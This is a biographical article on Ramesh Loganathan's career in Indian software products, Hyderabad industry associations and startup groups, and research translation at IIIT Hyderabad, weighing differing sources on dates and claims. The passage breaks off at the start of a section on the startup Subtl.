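# Ramesh Loganathan: career in software products, industry associations and research translation at IIIT Hyderabad

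## Software engineering and management at Informix, Pramati and Progress, 1990–2015

Ramesh Loganathan is an Indian software engineer and manager who became Professor of Co-Innovation at the International Institute of Information Technology, Hyderabad (IIIT Hyderabad), a research university in southern India. Before that he spent about 25 years in the software industry, mostly working on databases, application servers and development tools that other programmers use to build business systems. He managed product development at Pramati Technologies, a Hyderabad startup that competed with IBM and Oracle, and then led the Indian development centre of the American company Progress Software. Much of the information about these years comes from Loganathan or his institute, but several of his claims about the Pramati period can be checked against trade journalism and benchmark records.

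According to IIIT Hyderabad's profile, *Ramesh Loganathan and a Hitchhiker’s Guide to the Startup Galaxy*, Loganathan took a bachelor's degree in electrical and electronics engineering at Sri Venkateswara University and a master's in control systems and instrumentation at Anna University, with a thesis on satellite guidance at the Indian space agency's satellite centre. *Mentoring young talents* (Swamy, 2008) dates the start of his career to 1990. He first worked as a software engineer at WTI Advanced Technology in Coonoor, then joined Integra Micro Systems to work on a database system. The profile places that job in the United States, but Loganathan put Integra in Bangalore when he listed his employers in 2004. From 1996 to 2000 he was a principal engineer at Informix, a large database company in Silicon Valley, where he came across Pramati's application server.

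### Application servers and the J2EE standard

An application server is software that runs a company's business programs and handles their transactions, security and database connections. When a customer pays a loan instalment on a bank's website, one part of the server receives the browser's request and passes it to a component containing the bank's loan rules. That component runs in another part of the server, the Enterprise JavaBeans (EJB) container, named after the part of the Java standards that covers business logic. The container opens a transaction, so that the debit from one account and the credit to another either both happen or both fail, and borrows a database connection from a shared pool. Because the server handles these tasks, the bank's programmers only need to write the loan rules.

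J2EE was Sun Microsystems' set of Java standards for such servers. In principle, a program that followed the standards could run on any vendor's certified server. Sun released version 1.3 in September 2001. Waters (2002) reported in *Suppliers rally around J2EE* that a server had to pass about 15,000 tests to be certified for this version. The previous version had required just over 5,000.

The certificate answered an objection to buying from a small vendor. A bank would hardly entrust its loan system to a young Hyderabad company if switching vendors later meant rewriting the program. Jay Pullur, Pramati's co-founder and chief executive, told Dataquest that because of standards, customers were no longer "locked in" to their first vendor. In *WebSphere Gets J2EE Nod* (Taft, 2002), a vice president at the payroll company ADP similarly said that certification let the firm compare suppliers on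 merit, although ADP had chosen IBM's WebSphere.

Pramati built its sales pitch on this. wiredscribe (2011), in *pramati plays with big boys*, reposted a 2002 article from the magazine Express Computer in which Pullur described two kinds of customer. Small and medium-sized firms could not afford servers from IBM or BEA Systems, whose WebLogic was the other leading server. Large firms already owned one of those servers and wanted a cheaper second one that would run the same programs, so Pramati kept proprietary extras out of its server.

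Accounts differ on how much cheaper Pramati's server was. According to the Express Computer article, Pramati charged one-third less than its rivals, but Pullur told Taft (2002), in *An Alternative App Server*, that it charged less than a third of their price. Later list prices fit Pullur's figure. Pramati's standard edition cost $2,500 per processor in 2003 and 2004, and a reader commenting on an interview with Loganathan in October 2004 cited $8,000 for the basic edition of WebSphere.

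### Joining Pramati

In 1999 Loganathan happened into a meeting at Informix where Vijay Pullur, Jay's brother and co-founder, was giving a presentation. Informix was considering licensing Pramati's server and embedding it in its database to run Java stored procedures, which are programs that run inside the database. Loganathan's group took part in the evaluation. In *Remembering Jay Pullur*, a tribute he wrote after Pullur's death, Loganathan recalls being "super impressed" that a Hyderabad company had built a Java server while Java was still new. He had been planning to return to India and settle in Bangalore, but moved to Hyderabad instead in June 2000. He does not say whether Informix bought the licence.

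Loganathan was vice president of engineering at Pramati, according to IIIT Hyderabad, and still held that title in 2004. He managed the product lines, which included the server, a programming environment called Pramati Studio, a tool called DesignViewer and some custom tools. Swamy adds that he set up a technology consulting division. In IndicThreads' 2004 interview, *Pramati 4.1 and beyond*, Loganathan recalled that building products in Hyderabad had meant starting with "near-zero expertise" in configuration management, documentation and other routine parts of the work, which the company had to teach itself. It had employed a usability and graphics designer since it had only six people.

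Loganathan dated the company's founding to 1997 in that 2004 interview, but to 1998 in the tribute, which dates from about 2021. Other sources also differ. Burt (2001), in *J2EE App Server On Way*, called Pramati a four-year-old company in December 2001, which points to 1997, while Pramati's own timeline *This is us* and Jay Pullur's obituary in Siasat both give 1998. The brothers may have begun work in one year and set up the company in the next, but Loganathan doesn't say so in either account.

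The second difference concerns JavaOne 1999, Sun's annual conference for Java developers. In 2004 Loganathan counted Pramati among three companies there with an EJB implementation, but in the tribute he named only Pramati and WebLogic. This difference is easier to reconcile, because in the tribute he was counting companies that had the full server-side stack of EJB and servlets (the components that answer web requests). A third company with only EJB would fit both statements. Either way, Pramati was very early. If his 2004 account is right, it was also the only company at JavaOne 2001 with the next version, EJB 2.0.

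### The certification race and the benchmarks

Loganathan called the J2EE 1.3 certificate his "personal high" at Pramati. He said in 2004 that the company got it a week ahead of IBM. According to the tribute, the heads of WebLogic and Oracle had challenged each other at JavaOne 2001 to be first, and Pramati finished that December, followed by IBM a week later, WebLogic after a month and Oracle after three months.

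Press reports from the time support the first part. Burt reported Pramati's announcement on 18 December 2001, and Taft dated IBM's to about a week later. A Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation benchmark record (SPEC, 2002) also gives December 2001 as the month Pramati's server passed the compatibility tests, though Pramati filled in that form itself. However, a newsletter item by Brown, *WEBSPHERE BAGS FIRST J2EE 1.3 CERTIFICATION TITLE*, declared IBM the first vendor to pass, and an IBM manager told Taft that none of the companies claiming compliance over the previous six months had a certificate yet. Brown wrote for a WebSphere publication, and ServerWatch's *Pramati 4.1, Improving on Excellence* (2010), a review first published in December 2004, credited Pramati with beating IBM. On balance the evidence favours Loganathan, but the dates are those of announcements, and the order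 of the certificates rests on what the companies said.

The week's lead brought Pramati, a Hyderabad company, coverage in the American trade press, but the advantage was brief. By early February 2002, according to Waters, IBM, BEA, Borland, Sybase and others had appeared alongside Pramati at a Sun event for makers of certified products. Pullur had promised general availability of Pramati Server 3.0 by 1 January, but it came out only in March.

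In 2004, Loganathan also singled out the attention Pramati received for its ECperf submissions in 2002. ECperf was a benchmark that timed J2EE servers as they handled the orders, production and supplies of an imaginary manufacturer. SPEC lists Pramati in the expert group behind it, alongside IBM, BEA, Oracle and Sun. Loganathan mentioned only the attention, but Pramati has since claimed a win, writing in its timeline that its server "wins ECPerf performance race".

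That is hard to reconcile with the published scores. On 16 July 2002, Sun and Oracle (2002) announced a record of 61,862 operations a minute, 39 percent above IBM's best result. Two weeks earlier, ITWeb's *Oracle9i application server achieves record results in industry benchmark* (2002) carried Oracle's claim to lead in both speed and price-performance. These are press releases from competitors, and Pramati may have led on some measure in another month. Pramati's timeline gives neither a score nor a date.

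The figures are firmer for ECperf's successor, SPECjAppServer2001, which SPEC released in September 2002. Pramati ran it within a fortnight. Its test system completed 57.38 business operations per second and had a total price of $63,211, or about $1,102 for each operation per second. In the same quarter and category, Sybase reached 202.12 operations per second at $333 each and Oracle 189.63 at $507. Borland, in the single-machine category, reached 112.33 at $500. Pramati sold on price, but its cost by this measure was the highest of the four. The machines differed, however, and Pramati's database ran on a modest computer with one 1.3 GHz Pentium III, which could have held back the whole system.

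### The 2004 case for the product, and what became of it

Pramati had raised about $6 million in two rounds, the first from Citibank in 1999 and the second from Intel Capital and k1 Ventures, before the market slumped. Pullur emphasised the slump's benefits to Dataquest, saying it had cut the number of competitors from more than 50 to about half a dozen and made customers care about cost. Loganathan writes more bluntly in his tribute that the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the recession of 2002 "dampened all growth plans", and that the company reached its low point in 2004 before it "bounced back from the brink". According to IIIT Hyderabad, "existential issues in funding" forced Pramati to step back from the middleware laboratory it had opened at the institute in 2002.

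Loganathan gave the IndicThreads interview in that same low year, as head of product development, to present version 4.1. He argued that because J2EE fixes what a server must do, all certified servers behave alike in their basic functions, so buyers should compare architecture, performance, robustness and ease of management. He claimed that Pramati matched or beat its rivals on these while using less processing power, memory and storage. He also said that its management tools were much better than the competition's and that its engineers, who were based in India, could answer Indian customers faster than the large vendors did.

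Independent reviewers agreed with much of this. Porter (2003), in *Viva la Pramati differenza*, gave version 3.5 four out of five and found that its management console stood "head-to-head with the major players". He thought the server often performed as well as more expensive ones. When he tried a feature that was supposed to run programs from other servers unchanged, it worked immediately with one web application but failed with another. Most of the help links led to missing pages. A year later ServerWatch found the documentation much improved, ran version 4.1 on two old single-processor machines without trouble, and praised the administrative interface as one of the product's outstanding features. The reviews therefore support the claims about management and light hardware needs. Porter's impression also supports the claim about performance, but the SPEC figures are evidence against it.

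The case was weakest on competition from free, open-source servers. When IndicThreads asked about two of them, JBoss and Apache Geronimo, Loganathan replied that they had hurt the large vendors' pricing but "did not affect us much". In the tribute, however, he wrote that "the Java wave was lost (open source JBoss took over)". The statements differ partly because one comes from a sales interview and the other from a memoir, and even in 2004 he conceded that Pramati had some way to go before it could claim success. But in May of that year Montalbano (2004) had already reported, in *JBoss CEO Marc Fleury*, that some observers expected JBoss to do to commercial J2EE servers what Linux had done to proprietary Unix.

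The standard that let a bank replace WebLogic with Pramati without rewriting its programs also let it replace either with JBoss, which carried no licence fee. Pramati's remaining advantages were polish and support. ServerWatch thought the free servers less polished, but noted that Pramati was awkward to buy and had few resellers. Price also mattered less to big companies than Pramati had hoped. A reader of the interview observed that once a big Indian IT company had settled on a server, it used that server for almost all its later projects, whatever the price.

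Pramati kept making products, one of which Autodesk bought for $26 million in 2012, by Loganathan's account, but it survived by starting to develop software for other companies as well. Harigunani, a reporter for the Indian technology site CIOL, met Loganathan at a Java conference in Pune some time later. Loganathan, then vice president for middleware technologies, said Pramati had tripled its staff in 18 months.

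### The move to Progress Software

Progress Software, from Bedford, Massachusetts, sold databases, development tools and software for connecting business systems. It bought part of Pramati, and Loganathan became head of Progress's Indian operation. The date of the purchase is uncertain. IIIT Hyderabad gives 2008, which is probably too late, because a Progress vice president said in siliconindia's *Progress Software to expand Hyderabad center* (2007) that the company had started in Hyderabad in 2005 with an investment of $2 million.

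Pramati says the part Progress bought was Pramati Studio, its programming environment. This fits Loganathan's account in *Progressing in the SOA World* (Menon, 2008) that the Hyderabad centre's first big project had begun about four years earlier, with a team most of whom "had previously built a Java Studio product". In the tribute, he writes that Progress had already acquired part of Pramati by 2008, which also suggests that the purchase came before that year. The institute's profile repeats much of the tribute's wording and may have changed "by 2008" to "in 2008".

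No company filing settles the matter. The annual report of Progress Software (2006) for the year to November 2005 opens with three acquisitions, EasyAsk, Actional and NEON Systems. Pramati is not among them, but the purchase of a single product and its team might have been too small to list there. The most likely reading is that Progress took over Studio and its engineers around 2005 and that Loganathan formally changed employers later. Swamy wrote in March 2008 that Loganathan had "recently" become managing director. This reading does not fully explain Menon's account, in which Loganathan steered that first project while he was still a Pramati executive, though he may have led it from Pramati's side.

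The centre grew from 90 people in March 2007 to 140 engineers by September 2008. In December 2009, Business Standard's *Progress expands Hyd centre* (2009) reported a total workforce of 250 and a new building for 86 engineers, and Loganathan said that headcount had doubled in 18 months. In September 2010, however, Kanth's *Progress Software to expand R&D centre at Hyderabad* put the figure at 180.

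The centre had probably not shrunk, because Kanth counted only research and development staff, 180 out of 700 worldwide, whereas the figure of 250 covered everyone at the centre, which also did customer support and documentation. On that reading, Hyderabad had about a quarter of Progress's developers. Some of the company executives' claims about the centre should be discounted. In 2007 the vice president quoted by siliconindia claimed that Progress had moved almost all product development to India, when 90 of its 1,600 employees worked there. In 2010 the chief product officer told Kanth that, after hiring due by December, Hyderabad would house 60 percent of global research and development staff. Reaching that share would have required 600 new engineers in three months if every other site had stayed the same size.

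In November 2011, a speaker biography for NASSCOM's *(Un)Conference*, a session at the Indian software industry's product conference, described Progress's Hyderabad product development laboratory as the company's largest. Three years earlier it had been the second largest, after the head office.

### Service-oriented architecture and the Pacific incubator

Most of what the centre built was for service-oriented architecture (SOA), a way of building company software as separate services that call one another through defined interfaces. According to Menon, companies in the late 1990s connected their systems through adapters, code that translated between each application and a central message channel. As the adapters multiplied, the connections became as hard to maintain as the applications. Under SOA, each application offers its functions to the others as services. For instance, a program that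 checks a customer's credit becomes a service that the mortgage system can call now and other systems can call later, without anyone rewriting the check. An enterprise service bus is the software that carries calls and messages between services. Progress sold one called Sonic ESB.

The centre's first big project was Sonic Workbench, a tool for programmers who build applications on that bus. About 20 people worked on it for nearly 20 months. Loganathan credited its success as much to the team's independence as to its skill, since hardly anyone at headquarters was involved apart from the vice president of engineering and the product's chief architect. Management in Boston then reorganised the whole Indian centre around technical specialities such as adapters, programming tools and testing, so that one team in Hyderabad could serve several Progress products. This account comes from Loganathan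 himself, in a friendly magazine feature, but the growth in staff suggests that management was satisfied with the results.

In 2004, before he was selling service-oriented architecture (SOA), Loganathan advised designers to plan for it even when an application had no other systems to connect to yet. He suggested grouping the application's functions into large components, each with a clear business purpose and a single point of entry. He later co-wrote *SOA Approach to Integration* (Packt, 2007) with Matjaz Juric, Poornachandra Sarang and Frank Jennings.

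Loganathan sounded more optimistic about the SOA market after he changed employers. While still at Pramati, he told Harigunani that he was sceptical of "the numbers being flaunted", because many of the licences companies had bought were presumably unused and adoption was slower than expected. In September 2008, as managing director of a company that sold SOA products, he told Menon that the market was "coming to life now". Both statements could be true if the second came a year or two after the first.

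Loganathan used his posts on the Progress blog to argue as well as to sell. He saw telephone companies as early adopters because they had more systems to connect than most, and he remarked on the arrival of open-source SOA software. When the consultant David Linthicum proposed that SOA vendors switch to cloud pricing and take payment only as they delivered value, Loganathan called the idea interesting but wrote that he did not believe it would work.

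By 2014 Progress itself offered a cloud product, Pacific, which CIOL described as a platform-as-a-service. Customers built and ran their applications on computers that the provider maintained. On 29 August 2014 Progress opened the Pacific Incubator in Hyderabad for young companies that had a prototype of a business application (Progress Software, 2014). Each company would get work space, access to the platform and advice from Progress engineers, and the more promising ones could expect introductions to customers. Local universities could also take part.

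Loganathan argued for the scheme on the grounds that startups work "under severe resource and time constraints" and so need tools that speed up development. Progress also stood to gain, since a startup that built its product on Pacific was likely to stay a customer as it grew. The announcement also linked the programme to the new Telangana state government's plans for startups. Loganathan was involved in those plans too, as he was by then president of HYSEA, the trade body of Hyderabad's software companies. Jay Pullur had brought him into HYSEA in 2008.

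## Work for industry associations, startup groups and the Telangana government

### HYSEA and the presidency, 2008–2016

The Hyderabad Software Enterprises Association (HYSEA) dates from 1991 and represents Indian software companies, startups and the centres that foreign firms, including Progress, run in the city. HYSEA says it accounts for over 90 percent of Telangana's software export revenues and workforce. It helps the state draft and review its IT policies and sits on committees that administer incentives for the industry. It also trains middle managers and college teachers, and gives annual awards for exports and products. Volunteers from member companies lead the association, so Loganathan did this work alongside his job at Progress.

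His first role there was running the forum for product companies and startups. Loganathan writes that "we scaled it up significantly" but gives no figures. The March 2008 SiliconIndia profile supports the joining date he gives, since it describes him as already promoting student entrepreneurship through HYSEA and BarCamps, informal technology conferences where the participants give the talks.

Loganathan became president of HYSEA in 2014. IIIT Hyderabad says this happened "out-of-turn" but doesn't explain the phrase. He served until 12 May 2016, when the annual meeting elected Ranga Pothula of the software company Infor, according to Business Standard's *Pothula elected president of HYSEA* (2016).

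The fullest statement of his views as president is a February 2015 interview with Emani, in *Economic environment ideal for domestic IT surge*. Loganathan said that government had "always been a major consumer" of software and services in India, and would buy more as it computerized its own work and its services to citizens. This emphasis was somewhat unusual for the head of an association that measures itself by exports. The industry figures printed with the interview only partly support him. They show the domestic market growing by 14 percent in 2014–15, to $48 billion, while exports grew by 12.3 percent, to $98.5 billion. But the domestic growth is attributed to e-commerce, and there is no figure for government purchases.

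Emani also asked him about a report in which NASSCOM, the national software association, said that India should present itself as a provider of solutions instead of services. Loganathan, who had spent years at Pramati trying to sell packaged software from Hyderabad, divided solutions into two kinds. He thought Indian companies were "OK" at turnkey projects, where a supplier builds a complete system for one customer, but "just beginning to scratch the surface" in packaged software, which a company writes once and sells to many customers. He added that even in turnkey work the customer usually defined and designed the project and the Indian firm carried it out. He hoped Indian firms would help decide what to build in the next wave of projects.

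When he left office, he told Business Standard that cooperation between industry and government had made Hyderabad a widely recognised startup hub "in 2 short years". That timing is doubtful, because in August 2014 *Time to Get Set and Go*, in The Hans India, already credited the city with about 15 percent of India's new startups each year. The newspaper gave no source for that figure, but if it is roughly right, much of the growth came before his presidency.

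### Startup Saturday and the Headstart Network

Some of that earlier activity was his own, through the Headstart Network Foundation, a volunteer-run non-profit for early-stage startups. It is best known for Startup Saturday, a meeting held on the second Saturday of each month. IIIT Hyderabad's profile dates Headstart's founding to around the time of the State Innovation Cell, in 2017, but Headstart was founded about ten years earlier.

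Amit Singh, a founder of the Headstart Network Foundation, wrote in a post for the group (2017) that it began with BarCamp organisers in Bangalore. In 2006–07 they noticed that almost every startup that demonstrated a product at their events folded within a year. In 2007 they held a conference called HeadStart, where ten startups showed their products to about 2,500 visitors over two days. By March 2009 the group had held more than 60 meetings across many cities, according to the Headstart Network Foundation (2009). The sources disagree only about when the group registered as a company. Singh implies 2009, while the foundation's chapter page, *Headstart Bangalore*, gives 2008. The best founding year to use is 2007, which the foundation gives on its own website.

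Startup Saturday began a little later. The Bangalore meeting celebrated its first anniversary on 14 February 2009, according to Headstart Network Foundation's *Kreeo, MoovieShoovie, TringMe @Startup Saturday Bangalore* (2009), so it started in February 2008. In Startup Hyderabad's *Startup Saturday Hyderabad*, Loganathan recalled that someone from Headstart told him about it the following month. He was already running a small version with students at IIIT Hyderabad, and he expanded it after a few months. The date of Hyderabad's hundredth meeting, 9 July 2016, supports his account, since a monthly series that began in March 2008 and never missed a month would have reached its hundredth in June 2016.

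Headstart Network Foundation's *Hyderabad Celebrates Its Centennial Startup Saturday* (2016) lists Loganathan as one of Headstart's 16 founders and as a contact for the event. By his own account, however, Headstart approached him after it had held its first conference and opened its first monthly meeting. He may count as a founder because he was there when the group registered, or because he started the Hyderabad branch. His role in Hyderabad is much clearer, as The Hans India called him the main force behind the meetings there.

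Each meeting usually had a theme, a talk by an expert and pitches from founders. *Startup Saturday Hyderabad, March 2011* (Loganathan, 2011) describes a meeting about finding a co-founder. An angel investor (someone who puts personal money into young companies) explained what makes a good co-founder, and the founder of MoveInSync described merging his startup with a friend's. Loganathan met another experienced founder at the door and persuaded him to speak too. Founders from four startups then pitched, explaining what they wanted in a co-founder and why. About ten people interested in becoming co-founders attended, and most of the audience stayed for almost an hour after the talks ended.

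Loganathan told The Hans India that attendance had grown from 30–40 people to 80–100 in about six years. He and the other regulars questioned the founders about their plans but didn't offer answers. He said founders should come looking for questions that would lead them to a solution.

Startup Hyderabad reported that more than 600 entrepreneurs had the chance to pitch and network over the first hundred meetings. That is about six per meeting, so the figure probably refers to pitches rather than attendance. Evidence of what the meetings achieved comes mostly from personal accounts. Arpita Soma, who wrote the Startup Hyderabad article and had volunteered at the meetings, said her own startup found most of its clients through them.

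### The ACM chapter

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is an international society for computer scientists and engineers. Its Hyderabad chapter started in November 2009 at the prompting of P. J. Narayanan, a professor at IIIT Hyderabad, and held roughly monthly talks. In January 2011 it hosted ACM's second annual Indian meeting, which drew about 523 people from 167 institutions. ACM Hyderabad Chapter (2011) lists Loganathan as treasurer at the time and Progress as a sponsor. According to IIIT Hyderabad, he chaired the chapter from 2012 to 2014.

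In messages to the chapter's mailing list, Loganathan encouraged engineers in companies to write up their work for the 2014 International Conference on Software Engineering, a leading research conference. In *Pre-Conf Workshop on SOFTWARE ENGINEERING IN PRACTICE*, Loganathan (2013) invited them to a first session in April 2013 and remarked on "how little we know in the industry" about academic interest in such work. Each engineer would spend five minutes presenting an unpublished piece of work, such as a problem the team had solved. A panel would assess it, and a mentor would then help the engineer expand it for a workshop in June. In *ICSE pre-workshop*, Loganathan (2014) announced another workshop the following January, on testing cloud software, again with mentoring for anyone who wanted to submit a paper.

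### Advice to founders

Loganathan also wrote short, practical columns for the website Startup Hyderabad, some of which first appeared in the New Indian Express. Several are about how founders waste their own time or other people's.

In Startup Hyderabad's *Mentoring, how best to use the time*, Loganathan addressed the complaint that mentors do not reply. He wrote that founders often describe a problem and think they have described their idea, when the idea is the solution. He advised them to explain the solution, who will use the product, who will pay for it and who the first customer might be. He stressed the first customer because what persuades that buyer may differ from what persuades the hundredth. The message should end with exactly what the founder wants from the mentor, he wrote.

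Loganathan advises founders to listen once they get a meeting with a mentor. Startup Hyderabad's *Making the best out of mentor meeting time* says founders do not have to convince the mentor of anything. If the mentor disagrees, the founder may have explained the idea badly or assumed something false about the market, and will not learn which by arguing back.

Loganathan organised many startup events, although he was unenthusiastic about them. Besides Startup Saturday, he helped run August Fest, a two-day startup festival in 2014. In *Startup events*, he complained of a "deluge" of such events and told founders to attend only when one met an immediate need, such as finding a pilot customer or getting an introduction to an investor.

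His 2016 Startup Hyderabad column, *ACCELERATING THE START-UP ECO SYSTEM*, distinguished three kinds of support for startups. Accelerators put companies through a structured programme, incubators provide mentors and specialist advice, and co-working spaces mainly rent desks. He thought the difference between incubators and co-working spaces was fading, because founders who sit near one another share contacts and lessons even if nobody organises it. He called such peer support the most effective help a startup can get, citing "studies" but naming none, so the claim is better read as his opinion after watching many startups closely. He also suggested that co-working spaces could tell founders about government incentives and pass on their applications.

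### Two accounts of how T-Hub began

The startup incubator T-Hub opened in November 2015. Its founding partners were the Telangana government, IIIT Hyderabad, the Indian School of Business (ISB) and the law university NALSAR. Startups rented space in a five-storey building on IIIT Hyderabad's campus, and a few joined a programme that gave them closer help in return for a small stake in their companies. The government provided 400 million rupees for T-Hub's capital costs but left a non-profit company to run it.

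According to an IIIT Hyderabad profile, the idea for T-Hub took shape in three meetings in which Loganathan was "instrumental". On the new state government's first day in June 2014, HYSEA presented a proposal centred on research and innovation, at the request of the IT minister, K. T. Rama Rao. Loganathan mentioned IIIT Hyderabad, and at a brainstorming session on its campus the next day, participants decided to complete an unfinished building there to house T-Hub. The profile adds that an agreement between the institute and the government defined T-Hub's original operating model.

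The News Minute's *Inside T-Hub* gives a different account, which mentions neither Loganathan nor HYSEA. On 5 June 2014, a day after taking his oath, Rama Rao met Srinivas Kollipara at ISB and asked him how the government could make Hyderabad India's startup capital. Kollipara, a startup mentor who had helped bring 65 teams into IIIT Hyderabad's incubator, became T-Hub's chief operating officer.

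Chatterjee, Mateen and Pandey (2025) give a third version in *T-Hub*, a report from a management institute in Kozhikode. They credit B. V. R. Mohan Reddy, founder of the engineering company Cyient, with persuading the state's leaders to back startups instead of chasing large employers. Within days, Kollipara, Narayanan (by then director of IIIT Hyderabad) and ISB's dean joined a brainstorming session at ISB.

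All three accounts agree that IIIT Hyderabad played a part, and Chatterjee and colleagues confirm that the campus had three unfinished buildings, one of which the state paid to renovate. The dates may also match. If the "first day" in the institute's profile was Rama Rao's first day as minister, the brainstorming session took place on 5 June, the date The News Minute gives for the ISB meeting. Rama Rao may have held two meetings that day, or one account may have placed a single meeting on the wrong campus. He was hearing from several groups. The Hans India's *TITA team met T IT Minister* (2014), published on 5 June, reports that another IT association had also met him.

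Both accounts can be true, but one is better supported. Chatterjee and colleagues independently place Kollipara at the ISB session, while only IIIT Hyderabad puts Loganathan in the first meetings or mentions a HYSEA proposal. A new IT minister would plausibly consult the president of the main software association, but that would not make HYSEA the source of the idea. Around T-Hub's third anniversary, Kollipara told The News Minute that the idea "came to my head" four years earlier. The same article also called T-Hub Rama Rao's brainchild.

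The institute's other claim, about the agreement, is also hard to confirm. Some agreement must have existed for the state to renovate a building on the campus. But Chatterjee and colleagues credit T-Hub's founders as a group with the main features of the operating model, a non-profit company with six corporate directors for every four from government.

### The State Innovation Cell

While T-Hub was under construction, Loganathan belonged to an informal group called Hyderabad for Innovation, which included the directors of IIIT Hyderabad and two other technical institutes. The group met at members' houses to discuss how to encourage startups. According to IIIT Hyderabad, in early 2015 the organisers of a conclave invited about a hundred incubators and other supporters of startups, and the event led to a directory of such supporters.

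In its 2016 innovation policy, the Government of Telangana said it would appoint a chief innovation officer to promote innovation across government and industry, and that it planned to be the first Indian state to do so. The Telangana State Innovation Cell followed in 2017. Hyderabad District lists its tasks as promoting innovation and entrepreneurship in the state, encouraging new methods in government departments, and introducing innovation from school age. The News Minute (2017) also lists rural innovation and help for incubators and co-working spaces outside the main startup centre. The cell was meant to reach the parts of Telangana beyond T-Hub, which served companies that came to its building in Hyderabad.

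Loganathan led the cell as interim chief innovation officer in its first months. On 10 November 2017, Rama Rao gave Phanindra Sama, co-founder of the bus-ticketing company redBus, the appointment letter for the permanent post. The cell was created that year, so Loganathan's term lasted less than eleven months.

Little is known about what he did in that time. IIIT Hyderabad's *Ramesh Loganathan*, a staff biography, gives only the title and the year. The longer profile says he steered the initial phase. It also mentions work on networks for incubators, "enablers and innovators", but appears to attribute that work to the informal group. It names no programme that he started at the cell. Press reports of Sama's appointment do not mention him.

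## Co-innovation at IIIT Hyderabad: how research is turned into products

### From the middleware laboratory to a professorship

Jay Pullur introduced Loganathan to IIIT Hyderabad in 2001, while Loganathan was working at Pramati. He stayed involved after Pramati withdrew from its 2002 laboratory there for middleware (the family of software that includes application servers). According to IIIT Hyderabad, he became adjunct faculty within a year and taught three courses alongside his job. By 2011–12, he was the first person the institute's senior professors asked when they wanted an opinion from industry.

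IIIT Hyderabad dates his full-time appointment as Professor of Co-Innovation to December 2015, while *More about Ramesh Loganathan*, a speaker biography from eChai Ventures, gives 2016. He may have accepted the post in December and started in the new year. Either way, he was still president of HYSEA when he joined.

The institute hired him for his experience managing software products. He was perhaps its first faculty member without a research background, and he has said, "I'm not an active researcher". His faculty page lists him as Professor of Practice, a title Indian universities use for people who come from a profession. He heads the institute's outreach to companies and startups, and he helped set up its technology transfer office, which handles patents and licences. He also became chief operating officer of the Centre for Innovation and Entrepreneurship (CIE), the institute's incubator.

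### Four obstacles and their remedies

Loganathan's essay *Lab to Land*, written for the institute's website, describes why companies use so little university research and what IIIT Hyderabad was trying to do about it. He promised results by mid-2018, so the essay probably dates from 2017 or early 2018.

Loganathan admitted that industry engagement was "very low" even at IIIT Hyderabad, where he was in charge of improving it. Government grants were becoming harder to get. Industry funding was growing, but most of it paid for commissioned research or social projects, and licences and new products remained rare.

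His evidence that industry takes little part in research worldwide is weaker. He inferred this from governments paying for most research. But he also said that company engineers sometimes prefer to read a paper and build the prototype themselves. This use of research brings the university no money, so it doesn't appear in funding figures.

A company first has to find out that useful research exists. Universities list their papers, but researchers write the titles for other researchers. A paper on "semantic passage retrieval", for example, might help a bank search its loan contracts, but nobody at the bank would guess that from the title. Clearer titles would not be enough, because a technology may draw on several papers and a paper may lead to several technologies. Loganathan proposed a catalogue that describes each technology by what a company could do with it, supported by regular reports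 and workshops for industry.

A company that finds a promising technology wants to see it working, but the laboratory usually has only experimental code. Loganathan estimated that a prototype could take six months to build. By then the researchers have published their results and moved on. IIIT Hyderabad had earlier tried attaching engineers to its research groups to get better code. In January 2018 it launched Product Labs, an engineering group within the technology transfer office that turns laboratory code into prototypes that companies can try and license.

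Electronics For You (2018) reported that Product Labs staff would first identify a product that people might buy, then look for research at the institute that could make it possible, and then build a prototype and write a business plan. The catalogue works in the other direction, from finished research to possible uses. Starting with the market lowers the risk of building something nobody wants, but it can succeed only if the institute has suitable research.

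Someone still has to build a business around the prototype. "Research excites. But not products," Loganathan wrote, and few academics want to start a company. His remedy was the entrepreneur in residence, a founder or would-be founder who joins the institute, develops a product from its research and launches it as a startup under licence. He had described the idea in Startup Hyderabad's *Research can trigger deeptech startups?* while still adjunct faculty. In that version, the institute and the research team would own shares in the startup. He thought some of the best products came from researchers who became founders, but said they were rare.

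Co-innovation is meant for companies that already have a problem to solve. When a company commissions research, it often describes the problem in terms of its own business, so the researchers have to learn that business. The requirements change as the work goes on. The researchers also need the company's data and access to its internal systems, which it may be unwilling to give. For consulting, companies want an expert who is already working on their problem, but professors find that consulting interrupts their research.

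In co-innovation, the company provides the problem and the engineers, and the laboratory provides the research. The engineers know the business and already have access to its data, so the company doesn't have to send anything confidential to the campus. Changes in requirements are also easier to handle because the people building the product work for the company that wants it.

However, the arrangement requires the company to provide engineers, which many small firms cannot spare. IIIT Hyderabad also offers a sponsored programme in which Product Labs builds the prototype. This suits firms without engineers but may bring back the difficulty over data. Co-innovation also gives professors little reason to take part if the company's problem is unlikely to lead to a publication. Loganathan does not discuss who would own the result, although he mentions that academics often suspect companies of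 wanting to lock up intellectual property.

He also proposed ways to spread knowledge without a joint project. At "bring your own project" workshops, someone building language software could write the first version with help from language researchers. Under a scheme called Nurture a Lab, a company pays for access to a laboratory's professors and students but has no say in what they study.

Loganathan gives no figures for how often each obstacle stops a project, so the essay is a practitioner's assessment and does not show which remedy matters most.

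### A bank's problem under three arrangements

Suppose a bank's branch staff cannot find what they need in its thousands of pages of internal rules. The bank wants software that answers questions in ordinary language and shows the passage each answer is based on. A language-processing laboratory could help in several ways.

| Arrangement | Who supplies the engineers | What happens to the bank's data | What the laboratory contributes |
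|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned research | Mainly the laboratory | The bank gives the laboratory its rules and some access to its systems | New research, within a scope agreed at the start |
| Licensing | The bank, once a prototype exists | The data can stay at the bank | Finished technology |
| Co-innovation | The bank | The data stay at the bank | Research and advice throughout the project |

The arrangements differ in who fixes a fault, such as software misreading tables of interest rates. Under a commission, the laboratory has to fix it, but the two sides may dispute whether the agreement covered tables. Under a licence, the bank has to rely on its own engineers, who may not understand the method, and the researchers may have moved to another subject. In co-innovation, the engineers can describe the failure to researchers who are still working with them, and then test the new method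 on the real tables.

Licensing still requires the least effort from the laboratory's researchers if the software already works. Co-innovation makes most sense when the bank's problem needs research that nobody has finished yet.

### Subtl

Subtl, a startup that came out of IIIT Hyderabad, addressed almost exactly this problem. Its software read a company's documents, answered questions about them in a text chat and showed where it had found each answer. The research came from Manish Shrivastava, a professor at the institute's Language Technologies Research Centre.

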